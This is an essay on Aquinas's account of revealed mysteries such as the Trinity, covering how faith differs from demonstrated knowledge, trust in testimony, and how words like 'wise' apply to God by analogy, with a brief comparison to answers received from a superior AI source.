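# Revealed truths beyond human reason, and what they teach about answers people cannot derive

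## Truths within reason and truths beyond it

Christians believe in the Trinity, the doctrine that one God is three persons: the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Worshippers who use the Church of England's *At Morning Prayer*, usually called the *Athanasian Creed*, profess "one God in Trinity, and Trinity in Unity". They undertake not to confuse the persons or divide the substance they share. Each person is God, yet in the creed's words, "they are not three Gods: but one God".

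A woman who recites this and means it cannot prove that God is three persons, knows of no observation that would settle the matter, and cannot explain how one God can be three persons. If pressed, she may offer a comparison, but she will probably add that it doesn't quite work. She may be an accountant who checks every column of figures herself, yet she accepts this doctrine on trust because she believes that God made it known through Christ, the scriptures and the church that taught it to her.

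Revelation is truth that God communicates to people, whether directly or through prophets, scripture or a teaching community. Natural reason covers what people can find out from experience and argument, without revelation. In theology, a preamble of faith is a truth that God has revealed and that people could also prove by reason. In *Summa Theologiae*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas treats the existence of God as one. A mystery of faith is a revealed truth that people could not have discovered by reason and cannot fully understand even after God has told them. The standard example is the Trinity, which the Catechism of the Catholic Church classes as a mystery "in the strict sense". Jews and Muslims also hold that God has revealed truths, but they do not count the Trinity among them. *Mysterizing Religion* (2023), an essay in a law review, describes mysteries as truths that people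 cannot know "in the nature of things", however hard they study. Oracle knowledge is a similar secular idea. It consists of true answers that people receive from a superior source, here an AI system, and can neither derive nor fully grasp.

### Four ways of falling short of a truth

Someone who calls a doctrine "beyond us" may mean that people cannot discover it, cannot check it once they have heard it, cannot see how it can be true, or cannot understand the sentence that states it at all. These four meanings are easy to confuse, but ordinary examples show how they differ.

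Some truths are much harder to discover than to check. The number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Hardly anyone could find those factors with pencil and paper, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon.

Checking a truth is different from understanding or discovering it. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she dreamed of her grandmother's kitchen last night. He understands every word and easily sees how it could be true, but he could not have discovered it himself, and he can't verify it because he has only her word. A truth can also be discovered and still be impossible to check later. If only one man saw a meteor, nobody, including him, can check the next morning that it appeared.

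A well-known puzzle about three doors illustrates the inability to see how a thing can be true. A prize lies behind one of the doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, always opens one of the other two with nothing behind it and offers a switch. Contestants who switch win two times in three. Many intelligent people cannot see how that can be right when only two closed doors remain. If they play two hundred rounds with playing cards and count the wins, they become sure that it is right but still cannot see how.

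A traveller who knows no Finnish sees a notice that reads "Ovi on auki", which means "The door is open". He can't understand the sentence, but he could discover, check and explain the fact it states, because the door is right there.

Each of these inabilities may apply to one person, to everyone alive today, or to every human being. Most people could not find the two factors above with a pencil, but a computer could. A mystery of faith, as Aquinas and the Catholic tradition after him understand it, is out of reach for every human mind that relies on its natural powers in this life, however well educated.

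A believer reciting the creed could not have discovered the Trinity and cannot independently check it. The First Vatican Council's *Dogmatic constitution on the catholic faith* (1870), also known as *Dei Filius*, teaches that people can know God with certainty from created things by natural reason, but can know the mysteries only if God reveals them. Even then, the mysteries stay "wrapped, as it were, in a certain obscurity" for as long as this life lasts. *Dei Filius* allows that reason can reach some understanding of them, by analogy with what people know naturally and by tracing how the mysteries connect with one another. On this account, the believer understands something of the Trinity but does not see how it can be true.

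It is hard to tell whether a believer understands the sentence "God is three persons." The Catholic Church explains in its Catechism that early theologians took philosophical words such as "substance" and "person" and gave them "a new and unprecedented meaning" for this doctrine. Someone who knows only the ordinary meaning of "person" therefore does not yet know what the creed is about. In *dealing with apparent contradictions part 15 positive vs negative mysterianism*, a post on the Trinities blog, the philosopher Dale Tuggy distinguishes two kinds of defender of the doctrine. Negative mysterians think that people can barely grasp its meaning. Positive mysterians think that people grasp it well enough to see that it seems to contradict itself, but hold that the contradiction is only apparent. Tuggy thinks the negative kind predominated from the Church Fathers to the early modern period,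 and he calls their position risky because they insist that they largely do not know what they are talking about. A person who grasps nothing of a sentence can at most believe that it is true, whatever it means, which is much less than believing that God is three persons.

### Where Aquinas draws the line

The words "mystery" and "preamble" come out of a long argument among Christians about what reason is for. Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, had read the Platonist philosophers closely and found much in them that agreed with his faith. Anselm (1033–1109), a monk who became archbishop of Canterbury, gave the name "faith seeking understanding" to the programme of starting from what is believed and using reason to see why it is so. Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar, worked in the century when Aristotle's books spread through the European universities and made it urgent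 to say where philosophy stopped and theology began. The fideists, who hold that faith needs no support from reason or is opposed to it, belong to no single period. Historians often trace the attitude back to Tertullian, around the year 200, and the most famous modern name linked with it is the Dane Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855). In *The Necessity for Revelation*, the philosopher Alfred Freddoso describes a broader and recurrent Christian hostility to secular philosophy. He finds it in some of the thirteenth-century opposition to Aristotle, in Luther's movement in the sixteenth century and in Karl Barth's in the twentieth, though not everyone in those movements was a fideist.

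In *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas sorts the truths that Christians confess about God into two groups. Some are entirely beyond human reason, such as that God is three and one. Others are within its reach, such as that God exists and that there is only one God, and he thinks philosophers have proved them. He had a practical reason for drawing this distinction. He could argue against Jews from the Old Testament and against Christian heretics from the New, but Muslims and pagans accepted neither. With them he had to begin from natural reason, which he admitted "is often at a loss" in the things of God.

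Whether a truth lies within reason depends on what human beings could prove, not on what a particular person has proved. Aquinas remarks in *Whether it can be demonstrated that God exists?* that nothing prevents someone who cannot follow a proof from accepting its conclusion on faith. Freddoso goes further and says that almost every believer accepts even the preambles that way. A farmer who has never studied metaphysics is then in much the same position with the existence of God as with the Trinity, since he has been unable to discover or check either. But if Aquinas is right, some other human being could work through the proof that God exists and tell the farmer that it holds, while nobody could do this for the Trinity.

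Aquinas's first argument that some truths are beyond human reason starts from how people know things. People reason about a triangle from their grasp of what a triangle is, and someone who grasped that completely could reach every truth about triangles by reason. Nobody grasps what God is in this way, because human knowledge starts from the senses, and the things people sense are effects that fall short of their cause. From these effects people can infer that the cause exists and has whatever a first cause must have, but not what else it is. As Freddoso restates the point, we have no reason to think that making this world took everything there is in God's nature.

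Aquinas argues in *Whether the trinity of the divine persons can be known by natural reason?* that natural reason cannot discover the Trinity, because God's power to create belongs to all three persons in common. Creation is therefore evidence of one maker but not of three persons. A loose comparison, which is not his, is a firm whose three partners do everything jointly and sign every letter with the firm's name. A customer could learn a lot about the firm from its letters but never learn how many partners it has. Aquinas also warns that believers who offer weak proofs of the Trinity invite ridicule, because unbelievers will suppose that the faith rests on those proofs. For people who do not accept the authority of scripture, he says, it is enough to show that the doctrine is not impossible. His later followers were stricter. According to *The Trinity Naturally Unknowable*, Thomists in general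 hold that natural reason cannot positively demonstrate even that the mystery is possible.

Not everyone accepts that the Trinity is beyond human reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Richard Swinburne that there must be exactly three divine persons. In his view, a perfectly loving divine person would bring about another to love. Two could be selfish together, so perfect love requires a third whom both can love. It does not require a fourth, because one more person would always be better, and when no number is best, a perfectly good being does enough by stopping at some good number. A fourth person would therefore exist by choice rather than necessity, and so, according to Swinburne, would not be divine.

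If Swinburne's argument worked, the Trinity would be a preamble, but the same article contains serious objections. Samuel Lebens and Tuggy reply that a perfect being must have a loving character, but need not be in a loving relationship with someone like itself. Brian Leftow doubts that the argument stops at three, since cooperating with two others to love yet another is a greater feat than cooperating with one. Aquinas had met a similar argument, that nobody can enjoy a good thing without a partner, and answered that this is true only of someone whose own goodness is incomplete. He compared such reasoning to epicycles, the small circles that astronomers added to the planets' paths. These accounted for what the astronomers saw, but some other scheme might account for it too. Reasons of this sort show that a doctrine fits with other things once one has it. Swinburne's argument looks like one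 of them, and it is hard to believe that anybody would have arrived at the number three this way without already knowing it.

Interpreters also disagree about how much of the doctrine Aquinas put beyond reason. *Is the Blessed Trinity Naturally Knowable?* argues that he thought reason could discover processions and relations within God, roughly that something in God comes forth from something else, and that people need revelation only to learn that these relations are persons. But Aquinas says flatly that reason can know what belongs to God's unity and not what belongs to the distinction of persons, which fits the traditional reading more easily.

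### The peasant, the philosopher and the angel

Aquinas's second argument matters more for anyone who receives answers from a mind better than their own. Of two people, the one with the keener intellect understands many things that the other cannot grasp at all. Aquinas's example is a peasant (*rusticus*) who cannot follow the subtle theories of philosophy. An angel's intellect exceeds the best philosopher's by more than the philosopher's exceeds the most ignorant peasant's, because the philosopher and the peasant belong to the same species. The gap between God's intellect and the angel's is greater still, and only God fully understands what God is. A peasant would be mad to declare the philosopher's propositions false because he could not understand them. Aquinas concludes that a human being would be even more foolish to suspect a divine revelation of falsehood merely because reason cannot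 investigate it.

A reader who does not believe in angels can leave them out, because the argument needs only the modest premise that a mind could exceed the human mind as some human minds exceed others. A plainer observation in the same chapter also supports the argument. People are ignorant of many properties of ordinary physical things, and they cannot fully explain most of the properties they do perceive. If they cannot fully understand stones and plants, they may well be unable to fully understand God. Freddoso thinks the observation is as telling today as it was in the thirteenth century, despite scientific progress.

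But the argument only gives the believer a defence against one bad inference, from "I cannot understand this" to "this is false". Aquinas claims no more for it. He concludes in the chapter that what people say of God, even if reason cannot investigate it, is not "at once to be rejected as false".

The argument gives no reason to think that any particular claim is true. The peasant who cannot follow a philosopher cannot follow a fraud who uses learned words either, and the two may sound alike to him. When he hears a claim he cannot follow, his new odds that it is true are his old odds multiplied by a ratio: the chance that he would fail to follow the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that he would fail to follow it if it were false. If he could follow neither subtle truths nor learned nonsense, the ratio is about one and his odds stay about the same. With speakers of unknown quality,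 the ratio might be a little below one, because a fair share of what sounds like nonsense is nonsense. His failure to understand then counts slightly against the claim, but not nearly enough to call it false.

Aquinas's comparison is persuasive because he has already told us that one of the two men is a philosopher. A real peasant would have to find that out, perhaps by following some of the man's easier arguments, watching him predict an eclipse, or noticing that other learned people defer to him. The last step of the argument also assumes that the source is already known. Anyone who accepts that a statement is "a divine revelation" needs no persuading that it is true. A doubter asks whether God revealed it, and the distance between human and divine minds doesn't help answer that. Aquinas knows this, and three chapters later he offers separate grounds for trusting the source, chiefly miracles.

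The argument from degrees of intellect also does not answer someone who has found a contradiction in a claim, rather than merely failed to understand it. If a peasant catches a philosopher asserting something and its opposite, the philosopher cannot rebut him by saying that philosophers are cleverer. Critics of the Trinity say they have found a contradiction of this kind, so the argument does not refute them.

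### Why reveal what people could prove, and what they could not

Aquinas argues that God has reason to reveal his existence even if philosophers can prove it, because leaving such truths to unaided inquiry would do three kinds of harm.

Aquinas argues that without revelation, few people would reach the truths about God that reason can establish. Some lack the ability for such study, some have property and business to look after (and a society needs people who do), and some are lazy. Metaphysics, the part of philosophy that deals with God, comes last in the course because almost all the rest leads up to it, and not many people will work that long for love of knowledge alone. Those who succeeded would do so late in life, since the subject is deep, it requires much preliminary study, and Aquinas thinks the young are too swayed by their passions to be fit for it. Their conclusions would also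 contain errors, because human judgement is weak and plausible sophistry can pass for proof when mixed with real proofs. Many people would doubt even the sound proofs, because they would not feel their force and would see men with a reputation for wisdom disagreeing. With revelation, he says, everyone can share easily in the knowledge of God "without doubt and error".

This is hard to fault as an account of what most people can manage. The first two harms would apply to any difficult subject on which everyone needs the answer early in life. The third is weaker than it looks, because people who claim revelations disagree just as philosophers do. Aquinas himself had noted two chapters earlier that Muslims and pagans do not accept his scriptures. A person who turns from philosophy to revelation still has to decide which revelation to accept and may choose wrongly, so the freedom from error that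 Aquinas promises belongs only to those who choose the right one.

A few years later Aquinas began his *Summa Theologiae* with a wider form of the same question. The first article, *Whether, besides philosophy, any further doctrine is required?*, repeats the three harms in a single sentence, but only after another argument. Aquinas argues that human beings are made for God, an end beyond the grasp of their reason. People must know an end before they can direct their thoughts and actions to it, so if they are to reach this one, God has to tell them certain things that exceed reason. The *Summa Contra Gentiles* has a psychological version of this argument, that nobody strives in earnest for something he has never heard of.

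This explains why anyone would want such truths. On Aquinas's view, the mysteries are directions that the believer needs to live rightly, whether or not she can see how they are true. It also explains why the harms matter so much to him. Slow and patchy progress is tolerable in astronomy, but much less so when a person's salvation depends on the answer and she has one lifetime to act on it.

In *The Nature and Extent of Sacred Doctrine*, a commentary on this article, J. Budziszewski (2024) observes that saying we need revelation because revelation tells us so would hardly persuade anyone, and he reads the argument as resting squarely on reason. The steps do rest on reason, but Aquinas supports the premise about the goal of human life with a verse of Isaiah, and in the earlier *Summa* he defers discussing it to the third book. A philosopher who thinks that human fulfilment lies wholly within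 this life will reject that premise and can then reject the conclusion. Accepting the premise leads to the conclusion that people need a revelation, but leaves open whether they have received one.

One objector in the article quotes Ecclesiasticus to argue that people should not seek truths that are too high for them. Aquinas agrees that people may not seek such truths by reason, but says they must accept them by faith once God has revealed them.

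## How people assent to what they cannot prove

To assent to a statement is to accept it as true, whether because one sees that it is true or because one trusts the person who makes it. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 English edition), Aquinas adopts Augustine's definition of believing as thinking "with assent" and explains it by comparing belief with the other attitudes a person can have towards a statement.

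Suppose a schoolgirl hears that there is no largest prime number. At first she has no reason to lean either way, and Aquinas would say that she doubts it. If a slight hint tips her towards it, she suspects that it is true. If she then looks through a table of primes and keeps finding more, she will probably accept the claim but fear that the primes stop somewhere beyond the table. Aquinas calls this opinion. Later she learns Euclid's proof. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so at least one prime is missing from the list. She now has what Aquinas calls *scientia*, which is certain knowledge of a conclusion through its demonstration. His translators write "science". He reserves "understanding" for the grasp of principles that need no proof, such as that a whole is greater than its part.

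A girl who has followed Euclid's proof could instead have taken her teacher's word for the conclusion and been just as sure. That would be belief, which differs from science in what causes the assent. Aquinas argues that when a person has science or understanding, the thing itself is enough to move her intellect, so the girl who has followed the proof can't decide to reject its conclusion. With opinion and belief, the thing itself is not enough, and she chooses a side. She has an opinion if she still fears that the other side is right, and faith if she is certain and has no such fear.

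Aquinas attributes this choice to the will, which he says moves the intellect to assent. The will is a person's power to choose, and the intellect is the power to judge what is true. He means that a person can choose what to believe when the evidence leaves a question open. Nobody can decide to believe that Paris is in Spain, because the evidence already settles that question. But suppose a man's brother calls from a police station and says that he did not take some money. The man knows nothing about the money, so he can either wait for the facts or take his brother's word. If he takes his brother's word, he really does believe him.

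*Question Fourteen*, from Aquinas's earlier *Disputed Questions on Truth*, describes what moves the will. People often believe what someone tells them because it seems "fitting or useful" to do so, and they believe God because he promises them eternal life if they do. On its own, this would be hard to defend. A man offered ten thousand pounds to believe that the moon is hollow would have a reason to want the belief but no reason to think it true. The promise of eternal life also comes from God, whose word is in question.

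The *Summa* gives the believer more grounds for belief. Aquinas says there that she would not believe unless she saw, from signs or something similar, that she ought to. He lists the authority of divine teaching, the miracles that confirm it, and an "inward instinct of the Divine invitation". These give her reasons to trust the speaker, though they don't prove the doctrine. An objector in the same work argues that if she has a sufficient reason to believe, she isn't free to refuse and earns no credit, and that if she doesn't, she believes too lightly. Aquinas answers that she has enough reason to believe, but not enough for scientific knowledge.

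That answer fits the man on the telephone, who has known his brother for thirty years. Those years make it sensible to trust his brother but don't force him to. But reasons of that strength seem to justify only opinion, which Aquinas describes as accepting one side with some fear that the other is true. Any firmer assent needs another source, which Aquinas thinks is the will under the influence of grace, the help that God gives people beyond their natural powers.

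### Certain without being seen

Aquinas also says that faith is more certain than science, even though the geometer sees that the theorem is true and the believer does not see that the doctrine is. He distinguishes two meanings of "certain". Science is more certain in the sense that a person sees its truths more clearly, but faith is more certain in the sense that she holds to it more firmly and her assent has a more reliable cause. Aquinas argues that this is because faith rests on God's truthfulness, while science rests on human reason, which can be mistaken. He gives the example of a man of little learning, who is surer of what an expert tells him than of what his own reasoning suggests. Such a man should be much surer still of what God tells him.

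Someone who adds up a long column in his head and then hears a different total from a careful accountant is wise to believe the accountant. The comparison with revelation assumes that the hearer knows who is speaking. Let *s* be the probability that God really said a certain thing, and *r* the probability that the thing is true if he did not. If God cannot err or lie, the probability that it is true is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*. For a mystery such as the Trinity, *r* is presumably small, since without a revelation there would be little reason to expect it. If *s* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.01, the result is 0.901, so even with a perfectly reliable source, the hearer can be only slightly more confident that the mystery is true than that God revealed it.

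Aquinas would not accept 0.9, because he thinks the believer has more than outward signs to rely on. He says that God also gives her a "light of faith", by which she judges rightly what to believe, much as an honest person judges rightly about honesty. If she has this light, she may properly be more confident that God has spoken than the signs alone would justify. An outsider can't tell whether she has it, and someone who only imagined having it might describe the experience in the same words.

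According to *Question Fourteen*, even a believer who has this light keeps thinking about a doctrine, because she has accepted it without seeing why it is true, whereas the schoolgirl can stop once Euclid's proof has answered her question. Thoughts against the doctrine can arise in the believer even while she holds it firmly. Aquinas borrows a phrase from Paul and says that her understanding is "held captive", since something other than her own insight has determined what she accepts. On this account, a woman who lies awake wondering how God can be three persons may have perfectly good faith. Unlike someone with an opinion, she doesn't treat her difficulties as a reason to suspend her assent.

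The certainty also covers only what God has revealed. Freddoso, in his notes on Aquinas's *Treatise on Faith*, imagines accepting the Book of Revelation and calculating the date of Christ's return from it. If the date were wrong, he says, the mistake would lie in the human conjecture used in the calculation.

### What a proof does to faith

In *Whether those things that are of faith can be an object of science*, Aquinas argues that one person cannot both know and believe the same thing in the same respect, because he defines science, or knowledge, as being about what a person sees to be true, either directly or through a proof, and faith as being about what she does not see. If a believer who has taken God's existence on trust comes to follow a sound proof of it, she now knows it and no longer believes it in Aquinas's sense.

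The qualification "in the same respect" allows a person to know by demonstration that there is one God and to believe on trust that the one God is three persons. Two people may also hold the same truth differently, as when a philosopher knows by demonstration that God exists and an unschooled farmer believes it on trust. Aquinas extends this to the mysteries, saying that angels already see what human believers accept on trust about the Trinity and hope to see one day.

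Aquinas accepts that proving a preamble reduces the measure of a person's faith, but not that it makes her any worse off before God. Her standing depends on her love of God, which makes her ready to believe the preamble even if she couldn't see that it was true, and the proof doesn't reduce that readiness. He cares more about whether belief comes before the arguments. Someone who won't believe until human arguments persuade him has less merit, because he ought to believe on God's authority, while someone who already believes and looks for arguments because he loves what he believes has more.

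The strict separation is less convincing when applied to how people actually follow and remember proofs. A student who has just worked through a forty-page proof has good reason to worry that she made a mistake, and she is relieved when her professor says the theorem is correct. She seems to be relying on her own reasoning and his word at the same time. Twenty years later she may remember only that she once understood the proof, which is rather like taking her younger self's word for it. Aquinas's rule holds best for a short proof that someone can hold entirely in mind. He says the proofs about God are long and difficult, so many people who have studied them may still depend partly on trust.

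### The belief of demons

The Letter of James says that the demons believe and tremble, and Aquinas asks whether this belief counts as faith. A reader who does not believe in demons can treat them as a thought experiment about minds with excellent evidence and no goodwill.

He first imagines a prophet who foretells something and, as a sign, raises a dead person to life. Someone who watches this becomes convinced that God, who does not lie, is speaking through the prophet. The witness still does not see the thing foretold, so he is not in the position of the girl with Euclid's proof. The demons are like this witness. They are very intelligent and recognise from many signs that the Church's teaching comes from God, but they do not see for themselves that there are three persons in God. The signs "in a way" compel them to believe, and they resent it.

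In *Believing the Incomprehensible God*, the Dominican philosopher James Dominic Rooney (2020) thinks the demons reason from God's truthfulness to the truth of what he says. They conclude, without trusting God, that his message is true, as if they had overheard him telling it to someone else.

Suppose a detective has tapped a suspect's telephone for months and found that the suspect never lies to his wife. One evening the suspect tells her that the money is in the barn. The wife and the detective now both believe this, perhaps with equal confidence. The detective may have better evidence, because he has checked earlier calls against the facts. But only the wife has taken her husband's word. If he was lying, he has wronged her but only misled the detective.

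So inference and trust can give people the same belief with the same degree of support, but trust adds a relation to the speaker. Rooney explains why this relation should matter to Aquinas, who thinks that salvation is friendship with God. A man can wish to be friends with whoever mows his neighbour's lawn, but he can only be friends with someone he knows, such as Steve, who happens to mow it. In the same way, Rooney argues, people who know God only as the cause of the world cannot be his friends until he tells them about himself and they believe him. The idea also has modern supporters outside the commentaries on Aquinas, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Jackson (2022), in *Faith*, cites her view that having faith that something is so means believing someone that it is so.

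Rooney says the demons' belief is not faith at all, because they do not believe God. Aquinas allows them a kind of faith, but one that lacks affection for the good. Aquinas's human witness raises a difficulty for both of them. The plainer the signs, the less choice the witness has about believing, and the closer he comes to the demons. Someone who wants overwhelming evidence before believing is asking for the position in which belief earns the least credit. Aquinas can reply that the witness may still welcome what he hears, but then the merit lies in welcoming it, since he could hardly have avoided believing it.

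Trust in a speaker also explains why Aquinas thinks faith is all or nothing. He says in *Quaestio 1* that people of faith assent to something only because God has revealed it. A student can know some theorems of geometry and not others because each has its own proof, but the articles of faith all rest on the same ground, the truthfulness of God as scripture and the Church make it known. A man who obstinately rejects one article shows that he is choosing among them by his own judgement. Aquinas concludes that such a man holds even the articles he does accept only as opinions.

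This reasoning is sound when someone takes a source to be infallible, because nobody can consistently hold that a source is never wrong and that it is wrong about this. It doesn't apply to sources that are only very reliable. A cook who finds a misprint in a recipe book, such as two tablespoons of salt where there should be two teaspoons, can correct it and go on using the book because she never thought it infallible. A believer who assents to what a source says because she thinks it infallible would lose her whole reason for assenting if a single error were proven.

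### A science with borrowed principles

Near the start of the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether sacred doctrine, the theology that begins from revelation, is a science. He had learned from Aristotle that a science proves its conclusions from evident principles, but the principles of theology are articles of faith, which are not evident to anybody on earth. His solution is that some sciences take their principles from other sciences, as optics does from geometry and music does from arithmetic. For example, a theorist of music knows that strings with lengths in the ratio 3 to 2 sound a fifth apart and that strings in the ratio 4 to 3 sound a fourth apart. He concludes that a fifth and a fourth together make an octave, because 3/2 × 4/3 = 2, and leaves it to the arithmetician to justify the multiplication. In the same way, Aquinas says, theology takes its principles from the knowledge that God and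 the blessed in heaven have. Scholastic writers call a science that takes its principles from another "subalternate".

Salas (2024), in *John of St. Thomas (Poinsot) on the Science of Sacred Theology*, gives a simple example of how a theologian reasons. The theologian knows from experience that every human being can laugh and believes by faith that Christ is a human being, and so concludes that Christ can laugh.

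Many of Aquinas's successors criticized the borrowing theory. The historian Olivier Boulnois lists Henry of Ghent, Godfrey of Fontaines, John of Paris and Peter Auriol among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry of Ghent* describes Henry as perhaps the leading figure in the Paris theology faculty in the generation after Aquinas. Godfrey argued that a theologian who merely believes his premises cannot come to know what follows from them, because a conclusion is no more evident than its premises. The critics could have quoted Aquinas's own discussion of heretics, where he says that a man who holds a conclusion without knowing how to prove it has "merely an opinion about it".

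The Thomist reply that Salas reports comes from John Poinsot, also known as John of St. Thomas, who died in 1644. By then several Jesuit theologians were also denying that theology is a science. Poinsot answers that certainty makes a science, and that not everyone who practises it needs to have the evidence for it. A borrowing science by its nature depends on another science for its evidence. A man can therefore practise optics without having learned geometry. He has the science imperfectly, but it is still a science because the geometry that supports it exists. So Poinsot calls the theology of people on earth a science in a qualified sense.

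The man in Poinsot's example knows that if the geometry is right, a mirror of a certain shape will bring light to a point. The theologian likewise knows that if Christ is a human being, Christ can laugh. Godfrey could grant this, but he and Poinsot disagree about whether the theologian also knows the conclusion itself, that Christ can laugh. Aquinas comes close to conceding that this depends on the audience when he says that theological conclusions are as well proved "in the eyes of the faithful" as conclusions from self-evident principles are in everyone's eyes.

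Calling theology a science in a qualified sense seems harmless if one remembers the qualification. The larger difference is that someone who works with mirrors can take a course in geometry, or hold up a mirror and see where the light goes, while the theologian can do nothing comparable in this life. *Assent to faith theology and scientia in Aquinas* defends Aquinas by arguing that most other sciences stand in the same relation to their first principles. This is true of most individual scientists. A chemist uses a great deal of physics that she has never derived, but other people have derived and tested it, and she could talk to them.

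### The pupil and the teacher

Aquinas's critics worried about conclusions drawn from premises that nobody on earth can prove. Rooney takes up a related problem, how a person can learn anything from a statement she does not fully understand. He argues that faith gives people testimonial knowledge, which is knowledge based on someone's word. This is consistent with Aquinas's separation of faith from science, because Rooney uses "knowledge" in the everyday sense of true belief with an appropriate justification. In that sense, the schoolgirl who believes her teacher already knows that there is no largest prime.

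Her case is easy, though, since she understands the statement. Rooney says that a person who receives testimony needs to understand that the speaker is trustworthy and what the speaker's words basically mean. A believer has some grasp of "Father" and "Son" from family life, though Aquinas thinks such words apply to God only by analogy. The believer also assumes that God knows their full meaning. Rooney argues that she can then gain knowledge without fully understanding the words herself.

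He calls this suspension "teleological", from the Greek for an end or goal, because the believer puts off understanding in order to reach it later. His model is a passage in the *Summa Contra Gentiles* about a pupil who must at first accept his master's ideas on trust, since they are beyond him, but can understand them by the end of his training. Aquinas says the same of faith in the *Summa Theologiae*, where he quotes Aristotle's remark that a learner must believe. The believer will not see what she has accepted on trust until she is in heaven. For this reason Aquinas defines faith as a habit of mind that begins eternal life in a person.

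Every student accepts some things before understanding them, and someone who refuses to believe anything until he understands it can prevent himself from understanding. A beginner in algebra may learn that the product of two negative numbers is positive long before she sees why. If she refused to go on until she saw why, she might never learn enough to understand it.

But the beginner understands some of what she took on trust within a week, and more by the end of the year. She can also see older pupils who once knew as little as she does and now solve problems she can't read. Rooney says that believers too receive something in this life, such as theological or mystical understanding. The main benefit comes after death, though, and a doubter cannot ask anyone who has received it. A fraud can also tell his pupils that they'll understand later. Putting off understanding is reasonable when there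 are grounds to expect that it will come, and for the believer those grounds depend on her reasons for trusting the teacher.

### From believing experts to believing God

Rooney concludes by arguing that people may have a duty to believe God. He grants that people generally can't make themselves believe something by force of will, but they can refuse to believe a particular speaker, and are sometimes to blame for it. For example, someone who rejected the scientific consensus in favor of a pseudo-science would be foolish, even if they had never personally confirmed that medicine works or that astrology doesn't. Rooney reasons that because God is the greatest expert, refusing his testimony is the most irresponsible refusal possible. He connects this with Aquinas's view that unbelief is the greatest of sins.

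Rooney's argument moves too quickly from scientists to God. People who reject medicine are to blame because they can easily learn from hospitals and recovered patients that doctors know more about disease than they do. Most people who reject a revelation doubt that it came from God; they don't think God got it wrong. Similarly, a woman who bins a letter from her bank because she thinks it's a scam isn't calling the bank a liar. Whether she was careless depends on what the letter looked like and what she could have checked. Rooney's argument supports a duty to believe God for someone who recognises that God is speaking, which hardly anyone disputes.

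On Rooney's reading of Aquinas, people recognise that God is speaking because God gives them that perception by grace. Rooney acknowledges that he cannot defend this view in the article. It makes the duty to believe harder to defend, because a person without that grace lacks what she needs to comply. Aquinas considers a similar objection and answers that people are bound to do many things they can do only with grace, such as loving God. Quoting Augustine, he adds that when God withholds this help, he does so justly, as a punishment for sin. The comparison with trusting experts does not support that answer, since no one would blame a man for ignoring medical advice that he had no way of recognising as medical.

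The two duties also differ in what they require. A patient ought to take her doctor's diagnosis seriously and generally accept it, but she may fear that it is mistaken, and she would be wise to get a second opinion before a dangerous operation. In Aquinas's terms, her duty is to hold a well-supported opinion, whereas faith requires assent without fear that the opposite is true. Rooney acknowledges that human experts are less trustworthy than God would be, and a perfect source would deserve firmer assent. But the patient could reasonably give that assent only if she were as sure of the speaker's identity as of the speaker's honesty.

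However, Rooney is right to reject the excuse that someone hasn't worked a matter out for herself when she has good reason to think that the speaker knows. People who consistently used this excuse would have to give up most of medicine, history and geography, and would not know their own dates of birth.

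## What a believer grasps of a mystery

A patient whose doctor tells her that she has sarcoidosis may never have heard the word before. If she trusts him, she believes him, and she understands part of what she believes: sarcoidosis is a disease, she has it in her lungs, and it explains her cough. The doctor could explain the rest if she had the time and the training. Someone who believes a mystery of faith also understands only part of it, but no human being can explain the rest. Rooney allows full understanding to wait until heaven if the believer grasps the basic meaning of the words now, though it is not obvious how much she must understand to do that.

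### How "wise" applies to God

"God is wise" is easier to understand than "God is three persons", because everybody knows the word "wise". Aquinas examines such sentences in New Advent's *Question 13. The names of God*, part of an English text of the *Summa Theologiae*. He begins by rejecting two modest accounts of what they mean. The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides (1138–1204), whom Aquinas calls "Rabbi Moses", held that such sentences only deny something of God, so that "God lives" means that God is not like a lifeless thing. Others held that they only describe what God causes, so that "God is good" means that God causes the goodness in things.

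Aquinas objects that neither account explains why people call God good but don't call him a body. God causes bodies as well as good things, so the causal account would also justify calling him a body. Both accounts would also make "good" apply to God only in a secondary sense, as "healthy" applies to a medicine because it makes an animal healthy. Neither account fits what speakers intend, because people who say that God lives mean more than that he causes life or differs from a stone.

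Maimonides had already considered whether anyone can learn from denials alone. In the *Guide for the Perplexed* he imagines people who have heard the word "ship" but don't know what a ship is. One learns that it is not a mineral, another that it is not an animal, and others that it is not a plant growing in the ground, not flat like a plank, and not a ball. The last of them nearly has the idea of a ship. The denials help because a ship is on a list of familiar kinds of thing, and each denial shortens the list. According to Maimonides, God is not on the list, so a person who crossed everything off would learn only that nothing familiar fits. Maimonides would have accepted that result, but Aquinas thinks believers can learn more.

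Aquinas himself distinguishes the perfection a word signifies from the way the word signifies it. Suppose a woman says that her grandmother is wise. The grandmother acquired her wisdom slowly, she could lose it through dementia and still be the same person, and it is different from her kindness or her strength. People learn the word "wise" from cases like hers, so they tend to think of wisdom as one quality among others that somebody has. Aquinas holds that this is true only of the human way of having wisdom. In God, wisdom is the same thing as his essence, his power and his existence. "God is wise" is therefore literally true, and "wise" suits God better than it suits any human, but the people who say it cannot conceive of wisdom as God has it.

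Words such as "lion" and "stone" can apply to God only as metaphors, because having a body is part of what they mean. Aquinas adds that the thing from which people learn a word need not be the thing it applies to first. A child may learn the name "Eiffel Tower" from a souvenir keyring, though the name belongs first to the tower in Paris. Similarly, people learn "good" and "wise" from creatures, although on his view the perfections belong first to God, and creatures receive them from God.

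So the two uses of "wise" have different but related senses. Aquinas says that the word applies by analogy, and his example is "healthy". An animal is healthy, a medicine is healthy because it causes the animal's health, and a urine sample is healthy because it is a sign of that health. He insists that the senses be connected because otherwise nobody could argue from creatures to God. Such an argument would fail in the same way as reasoning that a river must lend money because it has banks and banks lend money.

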